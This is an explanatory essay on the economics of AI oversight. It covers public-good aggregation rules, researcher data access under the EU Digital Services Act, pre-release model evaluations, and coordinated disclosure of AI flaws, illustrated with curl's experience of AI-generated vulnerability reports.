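In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian illustrates the rules with a city's defences. If the strength of a single wall depends on the combined work of its builders, the rule is summation. If attackers come over the wall at its lowest point, the rule is weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the rule is best shot.

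The party contributing 5 units can usually raise the overall level only under summation, where all contributions are added together. Under best shot, where only the largest contribution counts, it would have to add four units, going from 5 to 9, to raise the level by one. The party contributing 8 could do the same by adding one unit.

### What each rule gives people a reason to do

Suppose that under summation a party gives up 1 to supply a unit of effort, and each of three parties, including the supplier, gains 0.6. Together the three gain 1.8, but the supplier has a net loss of 0.4. If each party considers only itself, nobody supplies the unit, which is ordinary free-riding.

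Under the weakest-link rule, a unit of effort counts only if everyone matches it. Suppose each unit takes 1 from the party that supplies it, and each matched unit gives every party 1.5. If all three parties are at four units, one that goes up to five loses 1 and gains nothing, and one that drops to three saves 1 but loses 1.5, so each does best to stay at four. The same is true of any other common level, so any of them can last, including zero. All three parties would prefer ten units to one, and none can gain by free-riding. Their problem is coordination, because each has to believe that the others will match its effort.

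That belief is harder to hold in a large group. An extra unit is worth supplying only if the chance that all the others match it is above two-thirds (1 ÷ 1.5). If the others decide independently, each has to be at least 82% likely to match when there are two of them, and more than 98% likely when there are 26, as in a group of countries the size of the European Union.

Under best shot, suppose that one thorough search costs 3 and gives each of the three parties 5. Any of them would gain 2 by searching alone, but a party gains 5 if it waits and somebody else searches. So one searches and the others wait, if they can settle who does what. If they can't, each may take a chance and search with some probability *p*. When all three behave alike, this is stable only if searching and waiting pay the same:

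5 − 3 = 5 × [1 − (1 − *p*)²].

The right-hand side is the benefit of a search multiplied by the chance that at least one of the other two parties searches. Solving for *p* gives about 23%, so 46% of the time nobody searches, although every party would have been willing to do it alone. Adding potential overseers can make a search less likely. With ten parties, nobody searches 57% of the time, because each relies more on the others.

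### When the overseers differ

Varian studied the teams of programmers and administrators who keep computer systems working, and allowed for the fact that some care more than others. In the model, a system works with probability *P*(*F*), where *F* is the parties' combined effort under one of the three rules. Party *i* values a working system at *vᵢ* and pays *cᵢ* for each unit of effort, so its payoff is

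*P*(*F*) × *vᵢ* − *cᵢxᵢ*.

A party acting alone adds effort until the next unit would cost more than the improvement is worth to it. Suppose *P* = *F*/(1 + *F*), so the system works half the time with one unit of effort and 80% of the time with four. Three agencies use the system, and a unit of effort costs each of them 1. A small agency values a working system at 4, a medium one at 9 and a large one at 25. Acting alone, they would choose one, two and four units respectively.

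| Rule | What the agencies do if each decides for itself | Chance that the system works | Chance if they maximised their joint benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | The large agency makes four units, the others none | 80% | 84% |
| Weakest link | At best, all three make one unit | 50% | 72% |
| Best shot | The large agency makes four units, or the medium one makes two, and the others none | 80% or 67% | 84% |

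The system's reliability depends on the party with the most to gain per unit of cost under summation, and on the party with the least to gain per unit of cost under weakest link. Varian concludes that when costs differ, a bigger group makes a system more reliable under summation and less reliable under weakest link, because a bigger group is more likely to include both somebody very willing and somebody very reluctant.

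Best shot is not quite equivalent to summation, although Varian treats it as such, with the keenest party doing all the work. If the medium agency has already made two units, the large agency would add two more under summation, for a payoff of 18. Under best shot, its first two units would only duplicate the medium agency's, so it would have to make all four itself, for a payoff of 16. It gets about 16.7 by doing nothing, so it leaves the job to the medium agency, which does it less well.

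*Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) proves that, under best shot, any of several parties may end up as the only supplier. It also shows that this supplier can gain by giving money to another party, who then supplies the good instead. In its example, two people each have an income of 8, and each person's payoff is the money they keep multiplied by the amount of the public good. If one of them supplies 4 units, the supplier's payoff is 16 and the other person's is 32. If the would-be supplier instead gives 4 to the other person, who then supplies 6 units, their payoffs rise to 24 and 36. A small regulator that expects to test a model alone might likewise do better to pay a larger one to test it for both.

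The order in which people act matters too. Under summation, Varian found that acting in turn never increases reliability and sometimes lowers it. If the large agency can commit first to doing nothing, the medium agency will make its two units, and the system will work 67% of the time instead of 80%. Under weakest link, acting in turn helps, because the first party knows the others will match it up to the level they want. Early public commitments are therefore useful for agreeing on a common standard, but may be harmful when overseers divide a workload.

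### What people do in experiments

In experiments, people contribute more under summation than the theory predicts. In a typical experiment from Ledyard's *Public Goods: A Survey of Experimental Research* (1994), four students get $5 each and can put any of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Each dollar returns 50 cents to the person who gave it, yet groups generally put in $8 to $12 of their $20.

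Hirshleifer suspected that part of the explanation was that the total contributed doesn't always determine how much of the good is provided. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules. The theory predicts the least free-riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. When participants took turns, the results strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules. When they chose at the same time, by sealed bid, they made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal.

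Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, describe a later best-shot experiment by Prasnikar and Roth. One player named a quantity, then the other saw it and named a quantity too, and both benefited from the larger of the two. The first unit was worth $1.00 to each player and each further unit was worth five cents less than the one before, while every unit a player named cost that player $0.82. If the first mover names zero, the second mover's best reply is four units, since the fourth is worth $0.85 and the fifth only $0.80. The first mover then earns $3.70 and the second $0.42.

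Participants played ten rounds, each against a different person, and quickly learned not to supply anything if the other player did. When they knew each other's payoffs, every first mover learned before the tenth round to supply nothing. When they knew only their own payoffs, the most common result by the end was still that one player supplied zero and the other four. Roth and Erev note that Harrison and Hirshleifer had found much the same.

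This is striking because people often refuse lopsided deals. In another game that Roth and Erev discuss, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. In theory, proposers take nearly everything, but after ten rounds their most common demands were still between 50% and 60%. Concern for fairness protected the second mover much less in the best-shot game. The players also supplied too little. Each unit benefits both of them, so they would earn the most together by supplying 12 units, which would give them $7.56 in total, compared with $4.12 for four units.

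These games were played for a few dollars, and a regulator that leaves all the work to another may damage its reputation. But the results suggest that the work can be left to whoever is known to be willing to do it if no one else does.

### Between the rules

Many real tasks fall between the three rules. Hirshleifer described a way to mix summation and weakest link by ranking efforts from smallest to largest and giving the larger ones less weight. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, efforts of 2, 5 and 8 give a total of 2 + 2.5 + 2 = 6.5.

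Cornes and Hartley use a formula that covers the whole range:

*X* = (*β*₁*x*₁^*ρ* + *β*₂*x*₂^*ρ* + … + *βₙxₙ*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*).

The *β*s are weights, and *ρ* determines how the efforts are combined. If each of the three efforts has a weight of one-third, *ρ* = 1 gives their average, 5. The result approaches 2, the weakest link, as *ρ* falls without limit, and 8, the best shot, as *ρ* rises without limit. At *ρ* = −1, a "weaker-link" case, the result is about 3.6, and one more unit of effort from the party at 2 adds about 15 times as much as one from the party at 8. At *ρ* = 2, a "better-shot" case, the result is about 5.6, and one more unit from the party at 8 adds about three times as much as one from the party at 2.

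Weaker-link cases give reason to doubt that groups will settle on a high common standard. Hirshleifer expected people under a weakest-link rule to settle on the best level that all of them would accept, but Cornes and Hartley point out that experiments have not supported this. Their weaker-link model has only one stable level, which stays below the best one even when the rule is very close to pure weakest link. Suppose each party divides 12 units between the common task and its own affairs, and its payoff is what it keeps multiplied by the common level. Everyone would be best off at a common level of 6. As the rule nears pure weakest link, the stable level approaches 4 with two parties, 3 with three, and 1 with eleven. This is because a party that cuts back alone lowers the common level by less than it saves, and the drop gets smaller as the number of parties grows.

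### Which oversight tasks follow which rule

Caparrós and Finus, in *Coalition Formation to Provide Public Goods under Weakest-link Technology*, list the aggregation rule (how individual contributions determine the total supply) alongside rivalry and excludability as a basic feature of a public good. Calling AI safety a global public good, as some writers do, therefore leaves open whether one country, most countries or every country has to act.

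Discovering a flaw in a widely used model is mainly a best-shot task, because one team's written finding can serve everybody who relies on the model, and the same finding from a less skilled team adds little. But searching involves luck, so the other teams still improve the odds. If three teams have independent chances of 20%, 50% and 80% of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 92%. Raising the strongest team's chance by ten percentage points brings this to 96%, while doing the same for the weakest brings it to 93%. That makes discovery a better-shot task. A second team adds most if it works differently from the first, because if all three teams use the same methods, the weaker two may find only what the strongest would have found, in which case the chance stays at 80%.

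The best-shot rule fits badly when finding a flaw takes patience more than skill. The summation rule applies instead, because the chance of finding the flaw depends on the total number of checks, and one good overseer is enough only if it has time to make enough of them. For a fault that affects one decision in a thousand, a 95% chance of finding it takes about 3,000 random checks. Ten agencies that check 300 decisions each have the same chance as one that checks 3,000, provided that whoever finds the fault tells the others. An agency that checks 300 and hears nothing from the others has a 26% chance.

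Keeping a dangerous system from operating in any jurisdiction is a weakest-link task. If 26 countries ban a system and the 27th lets a company run it and offer it online, people everywhere can be exposed to it. Caparrós and Finus put the European Union's measures against money laundering in the same category. This reasoning applies only to harm that crosses borders, since a country that lets a faulty system decide welfare claims mostly hurts its own residents. The laxest country also matters less if it lacks the computers to run the dangerous system or if other countries can block access to it.

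A country may also choose to be the weakest link because lax rules attract business. Caparrós and Finus find that countries that are alike don't need an agreement to deal with the weakest link. If countries differ and cannot pay one another, no stable agreement achieves more than they would separately, but well-designed payments make such an agreement possible. In the example with three agencies, raising everyone from one unit to two would leave the small agency about 0.3 worse off and the large one about 3.2 better off, so the large agency could easily compensate the small one. Caparrós and Finus also find that, paradoxically, the kinds of difference that make an agreement stable tend to be those where it brings little benefit.

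The law can also strengthen a weak link. Varian shows that making parties pay for the harm a failure causes does not generally produce the right effort in the weakest-link case. Instead, a court has to set a standard of care and hold liable only those who fall below it. Everyone then also knows which of the many possible common levels to aim for. This could work well among companies or agencies under one legal system. Sovereign states would first have to accept the court's authority, so payments are probably the more practical remedy between them.

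Reviews of individual decisions follow summation. If one office examines 200 cases and another examines 150 different ones, claimants get 350 reviews, and either office can add to the total regardless of what the other does. Reviewers' hours add up only if they can do one another's work. Within each case, the weakest link still matters, because a reviewer with time but no authority cannot correct a decision.

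Summation does not make free-riding inevitable. In the example where nobody supplied the unit, two-thirds of its benefit would have gone to other parties. But correcting a benefits decision mostly helps one claimant, and a country that doesn't pay for reviews can't get them from a neighbour that does. Free-riding is more likely over work that others can use, such as studying the reviewed cases for a fault in a shared model.

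### After the discovery

A best-shot discovery by one overseer protects people only if others act on it. In the Robodebt scheme, a tribunal recognised in March 2017 that a debt based on averaged income was unfounded, but its finding did not stop the department from averaging income.

Suppose a team has an 80% chance of finding a flaw in a model that ten agencies rent, and each agency then has an independent 90% chance of installing the repair. If an unrepaired agency endangers only its own claimants, the results add up, and on average 7.2 of the ten agencies end up protected. If an attacker can use any one unrepaired agency to reach records that all ten share, everyone is safe only when all ten install the repair. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 28%.

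In the shared-records case, better follow-up would help much more than a better search team. Raising the chance of discovery from 80% to 96% would increase the chance that everyone is safe to about 33%, while raising each agency's chance of installing the repair from 90% to 98% would increase it to about 65%. A government that pays for excellent research into flaws but leaves the repairs to whichever agencies have time may be spending its money on the wrong part of the problem.

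The best-shot formula also leaves out the work that surplus efforts create. A second discovery of the same flaw doesn't change the maximum, but someone still has to check whether the report is real and how urgent it is. If 40 people report one flaw and each report takes an hour to read, 39 of those hours may add nothing. The simple model predicts that all but one of the searchers would have waited, so many duplicates suggest that searchers also want something for themselves, such as a reward or a reputation. They could avoid some of the duplication if they knew what others had already found, but the company that receives the reports often doesn't share that information.

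## Who is allowed to see inside AI systems and platforms?

Companies that run AI systems keep much more than flaw reports to themselves. A social media company knows what its recommendation software showed each user, which versions it tested first, and what its moderation software removed by mistake. It could copy these records to every university in Europe at almost no cost. Vetted access opens such records only to approved people, which turns information that could have been a public good into a club good.

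### How many members should a club admit?

Buchanan's theory of clubs includes a rule for when to stop admitting people. A new member of a swimming club pays part of the cost but makes the pool more crowded. The club should keep growing until the crowding caused by one more member, added up over everyone, equals what that member contributes.

Suppose a pool costs €10,000 a year, members split the cost equally, and each extra member spoils everyone's swim by €1 a year. With 50 members, each pays €200 and loses €50 to crowding, for a total of €250. The total falls to €200 with 100 members and rises to about €217 with 150. The best size is 100, because at that point the roughly €100 a new member pays matches the crowding they cause, which is €1 for each of about 100 people. A bigger club might want a bigger pool, so Buchanan solved for the size of the club and the pool together, as Essential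 Scholars (2023) explains. He saw clubs as filling the gap between purely private goods, which are best used by one person or family, and purely public goods, which have no best number of users.

One research team's use of data leaves no less for others, but each team must be vetted and adds some risk that private data will leak. Suppose a team brings a 0.5% chance of a leak that would do €2 million of harm, and vetting it takes €5,000 of staff time. Admitting it then costs €15,000 on average, €10,000 of it from the risk of a leak. If the first team's findings are worth €100,000 to society and each further team's findings are worth 30% less than the previous team's, the sixth team adds about €16,800 and the seventh about €11,800, so the club should stop at six. If teams have to work inside a secure system that cuts the chance of a leak to 0.1%, each costs only €7,000 and the club should admit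 eight.

The result also depends on who chooses the members. Swimmers run a pool for their own benefit, but most of the benefit of research on a platform goes to people outside the club. In the example, a company that received a tenth of the benefit but bore the whole cost of €15,000 would admit nobody. It may even see a good finding as against its interests, if the finding is that its software harms teenagers.

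Companies used to decide alone who could see inside their systems, and they could withdraw access later. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) reports that Twitter, now X, withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023, and that Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking posts, in 2024. A British taskforce on data access, for which Boutopoulou worked, concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

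### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The European Union has taken part of the choice away from companies. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to the non-public data of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces the article, which sets seven conditions. Applicants must:

- belong to a research organisation;
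- be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose who funds the research;
- show that they can keep the data secure and confidential;
- show that they need this data, for this length of time;
- use it only to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats to elections, or what companies do about those risks;
- commit themselves to publishing their results free of charge.

The detailed procedure is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025):

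1. Researchers apply through an online portal. They can apply to the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base, or to the one in their own country, which makes an initial assessment and passes the application on.
2. The regulator in the platform's country decides within 80 working days, unless it gives reasons for needing longer. If it approves, it sends the platform a request that specifies the data, the dates and the method of access.
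3. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative. The regulator has another 15 days to decide.
4. If the platform still disagrees, it has five working days to ask for mediation, at its own expense. The regulator can decline. Mediation must start within 20 working days of the request and last no more than 40.
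5. The researchers receive access, which the regulator can end if they stop meeting the conditions.

If every stage takes its full time, researchers wait about 33 weeks. A court case would lengthen the wait, and the law firm Matheson notes that a platform may need to use Irish appeal routes if it thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data.

Researchers can ask for records that show how AI-driven systems behave, including the data behind recommendations, the results of tests on new features, and logs of changes to moderation software. Commercial considerations can justify stricter conditions on access, but they are not an automatic reason to refuse it. For instance, the regulator can require researchers to work in a secure environment without receiving copies, which keeps the data excludable even after they have seen it.

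Article 40 has a separate route for data that is already public on a service, such as posts that anyone can read. Researchers want this data in bulk because a topic like an election generates too many posts to read one by one.

| | Non-public data | Public data |
|---|---|---|
| Where researchers apply | To a regulator | To the platform |
| Who can apply | Members of research organisations | Also people at other non-profit bodies |
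| Must they promise free publication? | Yes | No |

The public route has fewer conditions but gives the platform more discretion. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator, surveyed 116 researchers between March and May 2025 for its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Of the 27 who had used platforms' own access programmes, two got all the data they asked for, 16 got some and nine got none. By May 2026, the European Commission had opened several cases over researchers' access to public data, accepted commitments from the online marketplace AliExpress and fined X.

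### Results so far

The route to non-public data opened on 28 October 2025. In the Irish survey, 103 researchers had planned to make 602 applications in the first year, 448 of them in the first six months. By 19 May 2026, almost seven months after the route opened, regulators across the EU had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The survey probably overstated demand, because it spread through research networks and so reached people who already cared about access, and because planning an application is much easier than writing one.

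A Commission official said that no researcher had obtained access by 20 May 2026 but that the process was improving, according to *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). Regulators had still not approved any application by 16 September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), which contains notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. One account from the same month describes the campaign group AlgorithmWatch as already using such access to study Google, but the group's own press release describes only a request for data.

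*If at first you don’t succeed*, by Goanta and Iamnitchi, describes an early refusal of their team's request for TikTok data about Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team, a legal scholar and two computer scientists from two Dutch universities, wanted to know whether hidden payments to influencers and money from live streams had helped to spread political content. They applied through the Dutch regulator on the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator refused on 19 February 2026, roughly at the 80-day limit.

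The application failed five of the seven conditions. The team had not adequately shown its independence from commercial interests, its data security, its need for the data and the period requested, or how it would reconcile publication with privacy. Its members worked full time at universities, but the team failed to prove that they belonged to a research organisation because the documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* now warns that the regulator assesses only documents in English or Irish.

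Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this. They applied before regulators had published much of their guidance, and they treated a legal procedure like a research grant application. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. The advice is sensible, but two members of the team had already taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 should work. If they could not succeed, researchers who lack that experience or a legal department have little chance.

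Access becomes rivalrous again at the vetting stage, because applications compete for regulators' time. Ireland was responsible for 15 of the 25 services that the Commission had designated by September 2025, and for 317 of the 448 applications that researchers planned for the first six months. Goanta and Iamnitchi regret that a weak application takes up space in a queue that other researchers need. But a queue of 49 applications is short, so its length alone does not explain the lack of approvals. According to Bruns's notes, regulators go through several rounds with applicants before even considering approval, which may prevent leaks but makes each application a lot of work to handle.

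### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The Act has no category for AI models, but about 159 million people in the EU use ChatGPT to search the web. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing risks, paying for audits and giving researchers access to data.

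In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect researchers to use Article 40 to investigate, for instance, how ChatGPT chooses, ranks and cites its sources. Such a study could show whether the chatbot sends fewer readers to news sites, or whether it relies on poor sources when answering questions about elections. OpenAI's European company is Irish, so these applications will probably join the same queue.

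It is less clear whether researchers can study ordinary conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and does not seem to have separated its functions. Its designation of Snapchat covered the social network but not private messaging. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function might count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If the Commission or a court disagrees, researchers could examine how ChatGPT finds a news article but not how it answers someone who is thinking about suicide.

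The right to public data may also give researchers little, because it covers what is publicly accessible on a service, and most of ChatGPT's answers appear only to the person who asked. Article 40 does not clearly entitle researchers to experiment on a model either. They can ask only for data, while the regulator and the Commission can require a company to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms.

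### Access granted by AI developers

Researchers who want to examine a model itself usually need its developer's cooperation, unless the developer has published the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Anyone with enough computing power can then download and study the model, and nobody can take the copies back. Their findings may not apply to the closed models that most people use.

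| Kind of access | What people can usually examine | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher programmes | The product that customers use, free or at a discount | They see answers but not how the model produced them |
| Government institutes | Some models before release | Agreements may be voluntary, and results may stay confidential |
| Outside evaluators | Some models before release, sometimes with internal information | The developer decides whether to invite them again |

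Researcher programmes can admit the most people because their members see little more than paying customers do. Developers can still exclude researchers by closing their accounts, and a researcher testing whether a model will help with a crime looks much like someone seeking that help.

Government institutes and outside evaluators see more, and earlier. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published reports on them. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, has also tested models before release. In its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text because METR had seen sensitive information. The report may still be accurate, but readers can't tell what an unapproved version would have contained.

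In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company said that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information and that the decision was not about safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. One of them reported being told that the problem was how they had communicated with METR.

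Evaluators often need a developer's staff to tell them what to test, so they will learn less if those staff are unsure what they may say. An evaluator that relies on a developer's invitations also has a reason to be careful about what it publishes, whereas under Article 40 a platform cannot drop a researcher for writing something unflattering. But developers have let evaluators test models within weeks, while nobody had received any non-public data under Article 40 after more than ten months. Public oversight would benefit from a right to access that is as firm as Article 40's but as quick to use as developers' invitations.

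### Good and bad reasons to keep people out

Privacy is a good reason to restrict personal data. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an academic's app collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users and a political consultancy obtained it, a leak that no one can undo. But privacy is a weak reason to withhold records that contain no personal data, such as a log of changes to moderation software. In the Irish survey, where researchers could choose several types of data, 55% expected to ask for data about a platform's systems or governance, 45% for summary statistics and 34% for data that directly identifies people. Platforms have also weakened their own case. According to Bruns's notes, they argued that researchers could not be trusted with sensitive data that they regularly sell to paying customers.

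Trade secrets deserve some protection, since a company that had to hand its recommendation software to competitors would have less reason to improve it. Article 40 removes most of this risk by excluding researchers with commercial interests. Security claims are harder for outsiders to judge. A spammer who knows exactly how a filter works can get around it, but a company can also use security as an excuse to refuse access, so it makes sense that the platform has to substantiate the danger and a regulator decides.

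Keeping people out also makes the research worse. Vetting selects for researchers with money and institutional support. In the survey, 58% named funding as a barrier and 47% the application process, and only 39% had access to a secure environment for handling data. In addition, 43% worried about legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying large platforms. If those researchers stay away, the ones who remain may be the best equipped or the least critical, and outsiders can't tell which.

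A small club also makes mistakes harder to find. If a team's agreement forbids it to share its data, other scientists can read the conclusion but cannot repeat the analysis. Goanta and Iamnitchi suggest that research on very sensitive data may need new forms of peer review. Regulators could also approve a second team to check important findings. The regulator must already publish a summary of each approved request, which helps a little because others can see what data exists and ask for it too, though they would have to go through the whole procedure themselves.

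### When the results reach everyone

A closed group of researchers can produce a public good if it publishes what it finds. Once a study shows that a recommendation system favours paid political content, voters, journalists and regulators can all use that finding without seeing the data. This is why the promise of free publication in Article 40 matters so much. An evaluator's confidential report to a developer may also lead to a safer model, but the public has to trust the developer's claim that it is safer, and other developers can't learn from what the evaluator found.

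Researchers must publish within a "reasonable period", which the article does not define, and respect the privacy of the people in the data. A vague summary could meet both requirements without helping anyone correct the system. A useful report has to describe the method and the size of the problem. It also has to identify the version of the system studied, because the company may have changed it since.

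The timing of access also matters. Romania held the first round of its presidential election in November 2024, and its constitutional court annulled the result less than two weeks later. Goanta and Iamnitchi could not apply for TikTok's data until the following October. Even if the Irish regulator had approved the application, TikTok could have used the objection and mediation stages to delay access until about June 2026. The findings could still have helped other countries prepare for their elections, but they would have come much too late for the Romanian judges.

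## Does knowledge of an AI flaw lose value when it is shared?

A flaw is a condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows violations of its safety, security or other policies. Knowledge of a flaw is harder to classify than the benefits agency's audit, because some readers can use it against everyone else. If researchers publish the description of a security hole too early, attackers may exploit it before anyone has repaired the system.

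Most experience with this problem comes from ordinary software, where maintainers have dealt for decades with vulnerabilities (mistakes an attacker could exploit). They usually use coordinated disclosure, in which the finder and the maintainers keep a vulnerability secret until a fix is ready.

### From a private report to publication

A recent case from curl, the data-transfer program, illustrates the steps. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), blogged about the case before and after the fix came out.

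1. The finder reports the vulnerability privately. Luna Tong of Anthropic did so on 15 September 2026, using the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source software for vulnerabilities.
2. The maintainers triage the report, which means working out whether it is real and how urgent it is. curl's team confirmed this one within hours and graded it HIGH, the second-highest of its four levels.
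3. They write and test a fix. The team brought its next release forward by two weeks, but no further, because it did not want to make new mistakes in a hurry.
4. They warn others whom the vulnerability affects. The team arranged to tell organisations that build curl into operating systems, and customers with paid support contracts, ahead of the public.
5. They publish. The fixed version and the details came out together on 14 October.

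The knowledge was a club good for 29 days, and paying for support was one way to get access. On the thirtieth day it became a public good. Attackers could then read it too, so anyone who had not yet installed the new version was worse off than the day before.

### How a secret can be partly rival

Ten defenders can use the description of a vulnerability as well as one can. The rivalry is between defenders and attackers, since the knowledge protects defenders less if an attacker learns of the vulnerability before it is fixed. A single attacker can be enough to cause this loss, unlike congestion on a road, where the first extra driver does hardly any harm.

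A small calculation shows when it makes sense to tell one more person. Suppose that attackers who knew of a vulnerability before the fix would do harm *L*, that they would discover it by themselves in time with probability *r*, and that the new confidant would leak it with probability *q*. Telling that person adds an expected harm of

*q* × (1 − *r*) × *L*.

The middle term is there because a leak does no extra damage if attackers already know. If *L* is €10 million, *q* is 2% and *r* is 10%, telling the confidant adds €180,000 of expected harm, so it is a bad idea if the warning would save the confidant only €100,000. If attackers are 80% likely to find the vulnerability anyway, the added harm falls to €40,000 and the warning is worthwhile. The warning is also worthwhile for a minor vulnerability with an *L* of €1 million and an *r* of 10%, because the added harm is only €18,000.

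Once everyone has installed the fix, *L* is zero. The knowledge is then no more rival than any other text, and other programmers can use it to avoid the same mistake. So the rivalry lasts only until everyone has the fix.

### Whom to tell about a flaw in an AI system

Coordinated disclosure works only if the finder knows whom to tell. Someone who finds a flaw in curl can tell curl's team, but it is often unclear who should be told about a flaw in an AI system. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found this in *FLARE-AI* when they compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They built on earlier proposals, including one by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee in 2024 to extend coordinated disclosure to AI flaws that are not security vulnerabilities.

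Many AI researchers did not know that the reporting systems existed, or which one covered the flaw they had found. Four of the 12 systems accepted reports only about one developer's products. The forms had between seven and 53 fields and used different categories for flaws and harms. Only three systems let people report anonymously. Only two asked whether the finder had already made the flaw public or was about to, although recipients said they needed to know this to decide which reports to handle first. Most systems gave no guidance on child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence of a flaw.

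The same flaw can affect models from many companies, and arrangements for reporting flaws work worst in these cases. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. The person who finds a flaw therefore has to notify each developer separately, on a different form each time. If they notify only one company, the others may remain exposed, because that company has a commercial reason not to warn its competitors.

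FLARE-AI, the system that Longpre and colleagues built in response, replaces these forms with a single submission. The finder first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, FLARE-AI directs the finder to the proper authorities and takes no report. Otherwise it shows only the questions that fit the case, with six compulsory fields and up to 30 in total. It then produces a report in a standard format that other software can read. The finder can just download the report, or can also have FLARE-AI send it to recipients chosen from a list of developers, security agencies and databases.

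A demonstration version of FLARE-AI is online, and several organisations have committed to receiving reports through it. Security researchers tried early prototypes on real flaws they had already found. No one yet knows whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and Longpre and colleagues leave that to future research.

Easier sharing also increases the risk of leaks and the work of triage. If each of 12 recipients had a 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 22%. Longpre and colleagues recognise that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI does not store reports. Every recipient must also triage what it receives, so a report that takes the finder an hour to submit could take each of 12 organisations an hour to assess. Ordinary software projects have already seen reporting become much easier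 while the number of people reading the reports stayed just as small.

### What happened to curl

Stenberg estimates in *The pressure* that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations. A small team looks after its security, and Stenberg normally works 50 hours a week on the project.

The curl project used to pay a bounty to people who found vulnerabilities. This made sense while finding one took long hours of skilled work, but generative AI then let people send in polished reports about functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. The project ended the bounty on 31 January 2026, and the flood of reports soon shrank substantially. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, thought a temporary move to a different reporting site might also have helped, so ending the bounty may not have been the only cause.

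The brief lull ended around March, when reports began arriving faster than ever, and this time most were good. By May, the team was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024 and twice that of 2025. According to daily.dev's summary of Stenberg's post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), about 15% to 16% of the reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities.

Several smaller batches, some from the public and others from searches with AI, give a similar picture. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits ran one of the AI searches, and two used Anthropic's tools. The figures are from Stenberg's blog, his post *curl on OSS-Scanner*, and his newsletters *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*, *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* and *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

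| Batch | Reported | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| One week's reports, December 2025 | 9 | 1 |
| One week's reports, April 2026 | 7 | 1 |
| Scan with Anthropic's Mythos model, May 2026 | 5 | 1 |
| A week's review by Trail of Bits, June 2026 | 22 | 1 |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 |

These batches are too small to show a trend, and Trail of Bits did not present all 22 of its issues as serious. The confirmation rate also does not capture a large change in what the rejected reports contain. Of the 40 reports that the team rejected in November, 36 described real bugs that were not security problems. Fixing them improves curl, but they did not need the urgent handling that a claimed vulnerability gets.

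In a talk titled *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg said that each report takes hours to days to check, that good ones take longer, and that the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem. If the average is eight hours, thirty reports a month take 240 hours, more than the roughly 217 that Stenberg works. At the 2024 rate of reports, the monthly total would have been 50 to 60 hours. If 15% of the thirty reports are real, the team spends about 53 hours checking reports for each vulnerability it confirms.

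Another example in the talk came from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents per finding. At half an hour per finding, having engineers review them all would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding.

In July, the curl team refused all vulnerability reports for a month, except from paying customers. One report still arrived at Stenberg's private address, and he ignored it. The maintainers came back rested. When the month ended, Stenberg knew of no harm but said it was too early to tell. The pause was still a risk, because if Tong had found the HIGH vulnerability on 1 July instead of in September, her report would have waited until 3 August.

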